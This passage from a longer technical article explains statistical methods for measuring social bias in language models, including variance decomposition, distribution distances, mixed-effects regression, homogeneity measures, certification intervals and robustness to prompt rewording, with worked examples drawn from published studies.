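Part of the problem may come from the sentences themselves. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of GPT-2, found that adding a simple prefix could change which group the model appeared to be biased against. A new set of verbs could therefore plausibly change a model's rank.

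The Wikipedia scores support the claim that T5 is more biased than BERT on sentences about what somebody said, but a claim that Llama 2 is more biased than GPT-2 would need to specify the kind of text.

### No replication so far

No one appears to have published a replication of these measurements or applied the framework to models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest successor, Yang's master's thesis from December 2025, proposes separate measures for a model's overall error, differences between groups, sensitivity to context and random variation in output. Its abstract describes a theoretical foundation and mentions no new results from models.

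The lack of replications is hard to explain by the time or computing required. The 120 occupations and the ten most frequent gender templates make 1,200 prompts, and an open model has to calculate its next-word probabilities only once for each. Anyone with access to a current open model could repeat the base and chat comparison in an afternoon and publish the full table of probabilities. The table would also show whether human-feedback training increases the spread between contexts or only moves the average closer to zero.

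## Other statistics and when to use them

Ordinary variance can show whether a model's answers have spread out, which volatility risk cannot do because it registers only the contexts in which the favoured group changes. Other statistics detect problems that both measures miss, such as when a model treats two groups the same on average but describes the members of one as if they were all alike.

### Splitting variance into four parts

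Yang's 2025 thesis divides total discrimination risk into bias (the error of the overall average), disparity (the variance between groups), sensitivity (the variance between contexts) and uncertainty (the variance from the random choice of words).

The split uses the law of total variance, which holds that the variance of a set of results equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Let y be 1 if an answer is male and 0 if it is female, and let r be the reference probability. The average squared distance from the reference is

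E[(y − r)²] = (E[y] − r)² + Var(y)

The law divides the last term by group, g:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | g]) + E[Var(y | g)]

Applying it again inside each group, with c for context, gives

Var(y | g) = Var(E[y | g, c] | g) + E[Var(y | g, c) | g]

Putting the three lines together produces four parts that add up to the total:

- Bias = (E[y] − r)²
- Disparity = Var(E[y | g])
- Sensitivity = E[Var(E[y | g, c] | g)]
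- Uncertainty = E[Var(y | g, c)]

In a pronoun test, the occupations in the prompt serve as the groups. Suppose a model gives men these probabilities:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Engineer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The overall average is 0.55, so bias is (0.55 − 0.5)² = 0.0025. Each occupation's average is 0.25 from the overall average, so disparity is 0.25² = 0.0625. Each context is 0.1 from its occupation's average, so sensitivity is 0.1² = 0.01. Uncertainty is the variance of a single answer, p(1 − p), averaged over the four cells, which gives 0.175.

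The four parts add up to 0.25 for any model, because an answer of 0 or 1 is always 0.5 away from a reference of 0.5. Only the shares differ. A model that gives each gender a probability of 0.5 everywhere has all 0.25 in uncertainty, while one that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man has all of it in disparity. Uncertainty is a fault when a question has a right answer, as BBQ's do, but not for pronouns, where the equal standard is an even chance of "he" and "she". The thesis's title nevertheless lists "ignorance", presumably meaning this part, among the possible mechanisms of unfairness. A researcher who reads pronoun probabilities directly can leave uncertainty out and report the other three parts, which add up to 0.075 here.

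Bias is tiny in the example because the two occupations lean in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, but disparity still captures these leanings. Volatility risk is zero because the nurse leans towards women in both contexts and the engineer towards men, but sensitivity still captures the change in how strongly they lean. However, sensitivity doesn't show whether the direction changes. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 have a variance of 0.04, and so do 0.30 and 0.70, although only the second pair switches from women to men. Volatility risk is 0 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so it makes sense to report it alongside sensitivity.

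Yang also proposes examining each group separately. For the nurse, the squared bias is 0.04, sensitivity 0.01 and uncertainty 0.20. For the engineer, they are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.15. The stereotype about the engineer is stronger, but both stereotypes are equally sensitive to context.

*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) illustrates why sensitivity and uncertainty need separate figures. Across 13 models, changing the observer in the prompt's framing moved a model's stereotype score by up to 0.133, and changing the date moved it by up to 0.091. Changing the temperature moved most scores by less than 0.01. The contrast is good evidence that the framing effects are real, but weaker evidence that uncertainty is small, because individual answers can vary at random while their average hardly changes.

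When each context has only a few repeated answers, sampling noise inflates the sensitivity estimate. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) derives corrections for this problem in a similar nested split.

### Distances between whole distributions

Suppose a model writes reference letters for two groups, and a judge scores each letter as cold (0), neutral (0.5) or warm (1).

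| | Cold | Neutral | Warm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

The averages are identical, but a member of group B is four times as likely to get a cold letter. Three common distances between the two groups' distributions, P and Q, detect this difference.

- Total variation is ½ × Σ|P(y) − Q(y)|. Here it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.6, so 60% of one group's letters would have to change category to match the other's.
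- Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) × log₂(P(y)/M(y)). It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without any overlap. Here it is 0.28.
- The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 60% of the letters must move by 0.5, which gives 0.3.

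Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence ignore the order of the categories. If one group received only neutral letters and the other only warm ones, both measures would be 1, and they would still be 1 if the neutral letters were cold instead. The Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.5 to 1, so it is the better choice for scores. The other two suit categories without an order, such as the jobs a model suggests.

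Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, used the Wasserstein distance to compare GPT-2's continuations of two sentences, one about a friend who is a baker and one about a friend who is an accountant. They generated 1,000 continuations of each and scored their sentiment from 0 to 1. The continuations about the baker were more positive, and the distance was 0.13. This means that the shares of baker and accountant continuations scoring above a cut-off differed by 13 percentage points on average, across all cut-offs from 0 to 1.

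Huang and colleagues averaged such distances in two ways. Their individual metric compares groups within each template and then averages the distances. Their group metric pools all the texts about a group and compares them with the texts from the entire test. Pooling lets opposite differences cancel, so if texts about bakers were warmer in one template and texts about accountants were warmer by the same amount in another, the group metric could be zero while the individual metric was large. Prejudice risk and discrimination risk differ for the same reason.

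Distances can also compare the answers given to different groups of users, rather than answers about different groups of people. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had Llama 2 13B reword questions as if a White woman, White man, Black woman or Black man had asked them. OpenThinker2 7B then predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. For open-ended prompts, the researchers converted the answers into embeddings, grouped them into four clusters, and compared how often each user group's answers fell into each cluster. Divergence between user groups reached 0.28, then fell to at most 0.22 after the researchers removed signs of the asker's identity and combined several answers.

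Their second measure is entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. They call it subgroup sensitivity:

H(Ŷ | X, t, g)

Here Ŷ is the answer, X the exact prompt, t the task and g the group. On the income task, the statistic was 0.28 for questions attributed to Black women and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other groups. Accuracy was also lowest for Black women, at 60%.

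The formula doesn't match its name because it holds the exact prompt fixed, so it measures randomness in repeated answers, which Yang would call uncertainty. If a model always predicted a high income for one wording and a low income for another, this entropy would be zero. Leaving X out of the condition gives the total entropy, which is 1 bit in this example if the two wordings are equally common. Subtracting the original entropy from the total gives the part that depends on wording.

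The simulated groups are a more serious problem. In a published example, the version attributed to a Black woman is a caricature that opens with "Hey girl" and misspells "education". It also includes Llama's apology for stereotyped language, which OpenThinker received as part of the question. The study shows that OpenThinker reacts to such text, but it is very weak evidence about how models respond to Black women.

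An auditor can also measure the distance between two models. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr compared 30 models this way and found that instruction-trained models often chose "unknown" when it was an option but still leaned towards stereotypes when they had to name someone. The distance between two models can therefore vary from test to test.

A distance between two distributions doesn't show which group fared better. If the total variation distance between the letters for group A and group B were 0.6, either group could have more cold letters, so a report should show the distributions alongside the distance.

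### Regression across many kinds of decision

An auditor who tests several kinds of decision, such as loans, visas and job offers, can use a mixed-effects regression to estimate the overall effect of naming a group and how much that effect differs between decisions. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) fitted one to the answers of Claude 2, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions in which "yes" was always good for the person. Combining nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each decision, or 9,450 prompts.

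The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". That total averaged more than 0.99, so this step discarded very little, unlike in many pronoun tests. They then converted the result to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fitted

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y is the log odds of "yes". X contains the person's age, gender and race, and β contains the fixed effects, which are the average effects of those traits across all decisions. Z identifies the decision, and u contains the random effects, which are each decision's departures from those averages. The residual is ε.

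Tamkin and colleagues call the estimated effects discrimination scores and measure them relative to a 60-year-old white man, so a score of zero means no difference from him. A score of +1.0 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98.

Suppose the effect of describing an applicant as Black rather than white is +0.5 for loans, +0.3 for visas and −0.2 for jobs. The average effect is +0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.36. If effects across a larger set of decisions followed a bell curve with that average and spread, about 29% of decisions would put Black applicants at a disadvantage, which an audit that published only the average would not show.

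Claude 2 gave women, non-binary people and non-white people higher odds of a "yes" than the baseline, and gave people over 60 lower odds. The effects were smaller when names conveyed race and gender. The method is still used, though the scores are now of historical interest.

The regression can only detect patterns that its formula has terms for. Tamkin and colleagues included no interaction between race and gender, so an effect specific to Black women would be spread across the separate scores for Black people and for women. They also modelled the effect of age as a straight line. If a model disfavoured 20-year-olds and 100-year-olds equally, the two effects would cancel and the age score could be near zero.

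Later audits often use simpler random effects. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tests masked models with

association score ~ gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait word)

The terms in brackets give each template and trait word its own baseline, which helps the result generalise beyond the sentences in the test. But the model has a single gender effect for all templates. If the effect varies between templates, the model hides that variation and usually gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. Since the effect of context is often the main question, an auditor should let the gender effect vary by template, as Tamkin and colleagues let theirs vary by decision.

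*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) uses mixed-effects regression to analyze language models' ratings of two varieties of Dutch, including Straattaal, which developed in multi-ethnic communities. The regression tests whether the gap between the ratings changes when the prompt asks the model to answer as a member of the group that uses Straattaal or as an outsider. Qwen3 30B's ratings went against the stereotype on five of six attributes, apparently because of its answers as a group member. Pooling all the answers would have made that look like a general property of the model.

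Regression can also help explain a gap. *DEPART* (2026) studies differences in performance between languages, and calculates how much of the variance between languages disappears when it adds facts about each language to the regression. Someone could do the same for occupations. If the variance between occupations fell from 0.0625 to 0.0125 after adding the share of women in each job, that share would account for 80% of the variance.

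### Groups described as all alike

Less variation is usually better for sensitivity and volatility, but too little variation in descriptions of people is a harm. For example, a model's stories about White men might cover many kinds of lives while its stories about Black men are nearly all about overcoming prejudice. Each story about Black men may be flattering, but together they reduce the group to one experience. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, treats homogeneity as the failure to look for in the representation of social groups.

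Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested this with GPT-3.5. They requested 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats such as biographies and horror stories. With 500 answers to each prompt, they had 52,000 texts. They converted each text into an embedding and calculated the average similarity of all pairs from the same prompt:

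Average similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × (sum of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if embeddings were arrows on a page, three texts about one group might point at 30, 40 and 50 degrees, and three about another at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Both groups have the same average direction, but the average cosine between pairs of texts is 0.97 in the first group and 0.57 in the second. A test that compared only the average directions would find no difference between the groups.

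Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about White Americans were. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about men were, and there was no gender difference among White Americans. The two most similar stories about African American men both began with "In a world divided by prejudice".

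Lee and colleagues' significance tests deserve little weight because the regression treats nearly 13 million pairs of texts as independent observations, even though the pairs are formed from 52,000 texts and each text appears in 499 of them. The sizes of the differences are more informative.

Text length can also distort the measure. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one embedding model, DeBERTa, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. In their survey of 31 studies, they rate Lee and colleagues' work as exposed to this problem, mainly because of its choice of embedding model. The rating means the conditions for an error exist, but the result may still be correct.

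Length probably doesn't explain the whole result. The texts averaged 26.6 words with a standard deviation of only 2.7, and Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with six other ways of computing the embeddings. One of these used mpnet, the model least affected by length in Liu and Shu's Reddit test. A placebo test would help determine how much length contributes. The researcher replaces each text with a random one of about the same length from any group, then recalculates the similarities. Any remaining gap between groups comes from length alone. On Reddit, this placebo reproduced 81% of a supposed difference between conservative and liberal forums.

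*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) again found that six language models wrote more similar texts about some groups than others. It also tested whether this happens because models are more certain of their next word when they write about those groups. Uncertainty hardly differed between groups, which helps to explain why raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. A model may be equally unsure which words to use about two groups but still keep telling the same story about one of them. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models described themselves while playing people from different groups. The descriptions were less varied for nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas.

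If a model understates the variety within every group equally, comparing the groups with each other won't reveal it. The researcher also needs to compare the model's answers with those of real people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) found that four models gave less varied answers than people on every question and on nearly every measure of diversity. In 100 answers to a question with five options, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three.

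*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) uses a variance ratio for this comparison:

Variance ratio = variance of the model's answers for a group / variance of that group's own answers

If people's answers on a five-point scale had a variance of 1.6 and the model's had a variance of 0.4, the ratio of the model's variance to people's would be 0.25. A ratio below 1 means the model has reduced the differences between individuals. But the ratio doesn't show whether the model's answers are accurate, because a model could match the spread of a group's opinions and get every opinion wrong.

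### Bounds on how often bias occurs

None of these statistics tells a company how often its users will see a biased answer. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, address this with a method called LLMCert-B:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts that differ only in the group, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession.
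2. The tester defines a distribution of prefixes, draws one at random and adds it to every prompt in the set.
3. The model answers the prompts, and a detector codes the set of answers as biased or unbiased.
4. The tester repeats this with 50 independent prefixes and calculates an interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

The interval comes from a 1934 method by Clopper and Pearson. Suppose k of n results are unbiased. For 95% confidence, the lower limit is the probability of an unbiased result at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer would. With 45 unbiased results out of 50, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.97.

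If all 50 answers are unbiased, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 0.93. This is the highest lower limit that 50 samples can give, so it does not suggest that 7% of the answers are biased. The 95% confidence level means that if many testers repeated the sampling, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

Chaudhary and colleagues certified nine models on 250 prompt sets about professions. The table gives the average limits for four of the models. The adversarial prefixes combine and alter texts that people have written to get around safety training.

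| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Random-token prefixes | Adversarial prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.42 |

The models look equally good until the prefixes become adversarial. These models are old, but the table shows how much a certificate depends on its distribution of prompts. Mistral's low figures are relevant to a public chatbot that people will try to abuse, but not very relevant to a tool in which employees fill in a fixed form. A certificate for that tool would need prefixes or prompts drawn from its actual use.

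The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the detector, which agreed with people in only 76% of cases on this dataset. More samples would narrow the interval without making the detector more accurate. The detector can also mistake randomness for bias, since a model may give two different answers to the same prompt. *Compared to What?* cites recent work that removes this source of difference by using the same random draws for both versions of a prompt. Refusals can also count as unbiased, and several models passed some tests by declining to answer.

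*Lumos* (2025) later rewrote the LLMCert-B test as a short program that makes the prompt distribution and the detector explicit. Anyone who publishes a certificate should state both, because without them the same interval could represent very different claims.

### Choosing a statistic

| The evaluator's question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Does a different group come out ahead when the context changes? | Volatility risk |
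| How much of the variation comes from the occupation or group, the context, and chance? | Four-part variance decomposition |
| Do two groups with the same average get different ranges of treatment? | Wasserstein distance for scores; total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence for categories |
| How much does naming a group change a decision, and does this differ between decisions? | Mixed-effects regression in which the group's effect can vary by decision |
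| Does the model describe one group's members as more alike than another's? | Average pairwise similarity, with a length check |
| Does the model make a group look more uniform than it is? | Variance ratio against answers from real people |
| How often will biased answers occur in a particular kind of use? | Clopper-Pearson interval over prompts drawn from that use |

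## Testing whether the result survives rewording

A researcher can calculate a variance or a distance correctly and still learn only how a model responds to one set of prompts. If asking the same question in slightly different words produces a different score, the original score is weak evidence about the model. Liu and colleagues' templates vary the wording a little, since "said that" and "stated that" are close to paraphrases, but they keep the same task and answer format. Later studies also vary the task and the answer format, and some of these changes matter much more than others.

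### Paraphrases and new questions

To measure the effect of one change, the tester has to keep everything else the same, including the groups, the permitted answers, the temperature and the scoring.

| What changes | Example | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | "Do you agree with this statement?" becomes "Is this a statement you agree with?" | Yes |
| Order of the parts | The instructions come after the text instead of before it | Yes |
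| Order of the options | Mary is option B instead of option A | Yes |
| Task | The model completes a sentence instead of agreeing or disagreeing with it | Not necessarily |
| Role | The prompt tells the model to answer as a sociologist | Not necessarily |
| Framing | "Should the school hire Mary?" becomes "Should the school hire Mary or James?" | Not necessarily |

A model can answer in one conversation that the school should hire Mary, and in another that it should hire James, without contradicting itself. If a reworded question asks it to choose between them, it has to reject one. A different result doesn't then show that the model is inconsistent, because the question has changed.

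Changing a single word can also change what a question measures. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) uses five versions of a question about agreement and avoids words such as "true" and "acceptable". A person may think a statement is true of many people and still not find it acceptable, so swapping one word for the other would have tested a different opinion. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) compares three versions of a prompt. One asked what share of people hold a view, another asked how common the view is in public discussion, and the third asked about endorsement. On 15 items, the rank correlations between the three sets of scores were only 0.18 to 0.47. The three questions have different right answers, so these low correlations don't show that the model is unstable.

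A simple check is to try each new wording on statements with an obvious answer, such as "Paris is in France". If the model's answers change on these too, the new wording is probably causing errors, and the tester shouldn't use it to measure bias.

### An early warning from small models

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 2,016 of BBQ's gender questions to 12 open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They used nine formats. One had no instruction, and the other eight paired each of four instructions with upper-case or lower-case option letters. They also rotated the options so that a preference for one position would not affect the comparison.

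On a scale from −100 to +100, the gap between a model's highest and lowest bias scores across formats was 4.6 to 12.1 points on ambiguous questions and 12.7 to 34.1 points on questions with full information. The models' rankings also changed, and the correlation between their ambiguous scores in two formats ranged from 0.77 for the most similar pair of formats to −0.18 for the least similar. Reminders not to rely on stereotypes were just as unreliable, since the ones that reduced a model's bias most in one format could do worst in another.

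Putting four worked examples in the prompt usually helped. It cut Llama 2 13B's gap from 34.1 to 7.5 points on questions with full information, but widened one Falcon model's gap from 4.6 to 12.5 points on ambiguous questions.

Even with worked examples, seven of the 12 models did about as well as guessing among three options, getting about a third of the questions right both with and without full information. If a model is guessing, its bias score will change for reasons unrelated to gender. The chat version of Llama 2 13B is better evidence, because it correctly answered 55% of the questions that gave full information. With worked examples, its bias scores still moved by 2.8 points on ambiguous questions and 6.8 on the others.

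### Five ways to ask whether a model agrees

Gan and colleagues ran a much larger test on eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 200 stereotyped statements, 20 in each of ten categories such as religion, age and disability. Starting from a neutral question about agreement, they varied the task, the role the model had to play, the source the prompt gave for the belief, or the tone, one at a time. Each of these four factors had five settings, with 20 templates per setting. Including the neutral one, there were 401 templates, which produced 641,600 responses across all statements and models.

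A separate experiment changed only the wording of the questions. Each model answered yes or no to five equivalent questions about every statement, at temperature 0. The answer changed at least once for 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%).

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a hosted model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. To find out how many, the researchers sent each model the same prompt three times for each of 40 statements. They compared the results with those from every possible set of three wordings, so that answers had equal opportunity to change in both conditions. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with rewording and in 6.3% with identical prompts, so about 60% of the changes seen with rewording would probably have occurred without it. For some models, identical prompts produced more changes than rewording did. Eight models that differ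 this much are too few to establish that rewording changes more answers than repetition does in models generally.

The overall scores give clearer evidence that wording matters. Across the five wordings, the share of stereotyped statements a model agreed with varied by 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B and 14 for Llama 3 70B, and the other six models fell in between. If answers had flipped at random, equally often in each direction and at the rate seen with identical prompts, the expected range for 200 statements would be only two or three points. The wordings must therefore have shifted many answers in the same direction.

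The ranking of the models was fairly stable across wordings. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the fewest stereotypes under every wording, and four of the wordings produced almost the same order. The exception was "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", which reversed the order of four of the 28 pairs of models compared with the overall ranking.

### Changing the task changes the ranking

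Gan and colleagues also rewrote the 200 statements in the style of four bias benchmarks: BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and CLEAR-Bias, which uses sentence completions and choices between two options. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the stereotype 6.75 percentage points less often than Llama 3 70B in the BBQ style but 24 points more often in the CrowS-Pairs style. Reviewers found serious errors in 17 of the 200 rewritten items they checked, but all nine reversals remained after the researchers removed those items.

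Some of the reversals are close to ties. But in five of the nine pairs, each model was ahead in at least one style by more than the sampling error of the statements would explain. A company that chose between those models using one benchmark could easily have made the opposite choice using another.

The tasks require different judgments, so the reversals don't mean that a model keeps changing its opinion. None of the researchers' 200 two-option prompts directly asked whether the model agreed with the stereotype, and many asked which of two people was more likely to have done something. In a small pilot with five statements and three models, the models rejected the stereotype in all 15 direct questions but picked the stereotyped option in 14 of the 15 choices. When asked afterwards for their own position, they rejected the stereotype every time.

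The most striking case is GPT-OSS 20B, which agreed with the fewest stereotypes in the test of five wordings but had the highest score of the eight models when the researchers averaged over 18 settings of task, role, source and tone. In those settings it gave the stereotyped answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who tried only paraphrases of the direct question would have confidently ranked GPT-OSS best.

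Changing one factor at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. In a further test of seven models, Gan and colleagues varied task, role, source and tone in combination. Tone alone accounted for about 1% of the variance in the models' choices, but differences in its effect between tasks accounted for another 4.7%. For example, an indignant tone might make a model reject a stereotype when it rates a statement but have no effect when it completes a sentence.

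### Spreading the same number of answers

Gan and colleagues used their existing responses to compare three ways a tester limited to 200 answers per model could allocate them. The goal was to estimate each model's average over the 18 settings that produced a clear choice, which together have 360 templates. They drew 10,000 samples for each method.

| How the 200 answers are spread | Average error, in percentage points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
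|---|---|---|
| All 200 statements in one template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of statement and template | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Stratified: 11 or 12 statements in each of the 18 settings | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Spreading the answers across settings cut the error by more than 80% without extra computation. Careful stratification hardly improved on a random spread, and it was slightly worse at ranking the models. Covering only some of the settings also reduced the error, to an average of 6.28 points with four settings and 3.80 with nine.

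The 18 settings include different tasks and roles, so much of the 10.63-point error comes from using one kind of question to estimate an average over many kinds. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of wording alone. In the worst 2.5% of samples, the single template missed by more than 51 points, which paraphrasing alone could hardly cause.

The target also gives each setting equal weight, so a prompt in an indignant tone counts as much as one that asks for a rating. Nobody knows whether users write prompts in that mix. A company that uses a model for one fixed task would do better to use all 200 answers to test many wordings of that task than to use some on prompts with an imaginary military officer.

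### Choices that the explanation rejects

In another experiment, Gan and colleagues required the models to give both a choice and a reason. Three judge models then decided by majority whether the reason supported the stereotype. The choice and the reason were inconsistent in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. In 31.2% of all responses the choice matched the stereotype but the reason didn't support it, and in 3.0% it was the other way round.

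GPT-OSS 20B had to choose "man" or "woman" to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology. It chose "man" and explained that the sentence was a common but inaccurate stereotype. The prompt didn't let it decline, so it may have chosen "man" only because it made the sentence recognizable. Counting only the choice would overstate how far the model endorses the stereotype. The choice still has to be counted, because a product may use it and discard the explanation.

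The opposite case can reveal a gap in the scoring. One statement described young people as too frail for real challenges. GPT-OSS completed it with "elderly". The scoring key counted this answer as unbiased, but GPT-OSS had replaced the key's stereotype with another one, and it went on to defend the idea that older people are frail.

The exact rate of 34.2% deserves some caution. On a sample of difficult responses, the judges' majority label for the reason matched the final human label only 75.9% of the time. Asking for two separate parts also changed the models' choices, which matched their choices on ordinary prompts in only 61.2% of comparable cases.

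### One person at a time, or two at once

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, converted existing benchmarks into two forms. In the isolated form, the model answers yes or no about one person or sentence at a time. In the comparative form, it must choose between two. They tested 19 open models and measured the difference between two groups, A and B, with a parity gap:

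Parity gap = average over the questions of [P(A) − P(B)]

In the comparative form, P(A) is the share of answers that choose A, averaged over both orders of the options. In the isolated form, it is A's share of the "yes" answers:

P(A) = yes rate for A / (yes rate for A + yes rate for B)

The researchers generated 25 answers to every prompt. Suppose a model would hire Mary in 20 of 25 isolated answers and James in 15 of 25. The yes rates are 0.80 and 0.60, so P(Mary) is 0.80 / 1.40 = 0.57, P(James) is 0.43 and the gap is 0.14. Suppose also that in the comparative form the model picks Mary 18 times out of 25 when she is option A and 16 times out of 25 when she is option B. P(Mary) is the average of 0.72 and 0.64, or 0.68, and the gap is 0.36.

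The table shows the size of the gap between men and women on ambiguous BBQ questions and on decisions that benefit the chosen person, such as who should get a kidney transplant. All the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | BBQ, isolated | BBQ, comparative | Decisions, isolated | Decisions, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.016 | 0.260 | 0.006 | 0.774 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.008 | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
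| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.016 | 0.342 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.034 | 0.036 |

Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women almost identically when it considered them separately, but chose the woman about 89% of the time when it had to compare them. Qwen3 30B's decisions, by contrast, were almost the same in both forms. Isolated questions can also expose stereotypes. When the ten main models judged whether single StereoSet sentences were odd, the gaps were 0.23–0.45, and comparison raised them to 0.51–0.65.

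Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparison reveals hidden discrimination. Comparison also magnifies small preferences. A model might score Mary 8.1 out of 10 and James 8.0, and hire anyone above 7. It would hire both in the isolated form, a gap of 0, but pick Mary every time in the comparative form, a gap of 1. A large comparative gap therefore shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. If there is only one job, the distinction matters little to James, because even a tiny preference excludes his group every time if it decides every case.

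When the text contained the answer, most of the difference between the two forms disappeared. On BBQ questions of this kind, the gap never exceeded 0.05 in either form. A recruiter who must use a model to compare candidates can therefore reduce the risk by supplying facts that settle the question, or can have the model assess each candidate separately against fixed criteria.

### Step-by-step reasoning

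The same researchers made the models answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. In the comparative form, most gaps shrank. Llama 3.1 70B's gap fell from 0.77 to 0.24 on decisions, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 0.23 to 0.02 on BBQ. In the isolated form, reasoning made little difference on most benchmarks.

The researchers interpret this as reasoning that reinforces bias, but their measure allows another explanation. A model that always picks option A chooses Mary in one order and James in the other, so its parity gap is zero. If models choose by position when they answer without reasoning, reasoning would raise the gap by making their choices depend on the people instead. Publishing how often each model chose option A, with and without reasoning, would show how much of the increase comes from this change.

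To test stability, Marcuzzi and colleagues wrote 54 versions of each prompt by combining three opening lines, three answer instructions, three closing lines and two orders of the parts. With 25 answers per version, a single question required 1,350 answers, so they used only three small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They didn't reword the benchmark's text because a language model might have added its own biases while paraphrasing it. One opening line described the model as "a helpful assistant" and the other two described it as an expert, so the versions differ slightly in the role they give the model as well as in wording.

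Bias scores varied less across the 54 versions when the models reasoned first, especially in the comparative form. A tester therefore needs fewer wordings to measure a model that reasons. But reasoning also made the preference larger, and a larger, steadier preference is less likely to disappear when a user rephrases a request.

### Neutral and "random" answers

Marcuzzi and colleagues then let the models decline to choose. In the comparative form, Llama 3.1 70B declined for 91.9% of the decisions and 92.6% of the BBQ questions. The researchers report that this option rarely moved the gap by more than five percentage points, but in their own results for gender, it did so in 23 of 50 cases across ten models and five benchmarks. On BBQ, the gender gap fell by more than five points for nine of the ten models, including a drop from 0.342 to 0.054 for Qwen3.6 35B.

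A smaller average gap doesn't show that the remaining answers were fair, either. If a model gives only neutral answers to a prompt, the formula sets both groups to 0.5, which counts as a gap of zero. The average gap can therefore shrink even if the model is as skewed as ever when it names someone, so readers need the counts here too. On benchmarks where models declined less often, such as StereoSet, the gap hardly moved, which suggests that the preferences persist.

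Models sometimes write that they have no basis for a decision and will pick at random. The researchers searched for such explanations and checked whether the model still picked the same person after the options changed places. Independent random picks would match half the time. Llama 3.1 70B picked the same person 89.8% of the time on decisions. Qwen2.5 32B did so only 29.3% of the time on BBQ, which means it mostly stuck with the same letter. The search terms included "ambiguous" and "unknown", so the search also caught answers that never claimed to be random.

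Directly instructing a model to answer randomly is a better test, and the models differed widely on it. Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 0.72 on decisions. Qwen3.6 35B stayed within about 0.05 of zero on four of the five benchmarks and had a gap of 0.22 on the fifth. Users can't rely on model output that reports a coin toss, and a program that needs a random choice should generate the random number itself.

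### When the prompt reveals the test

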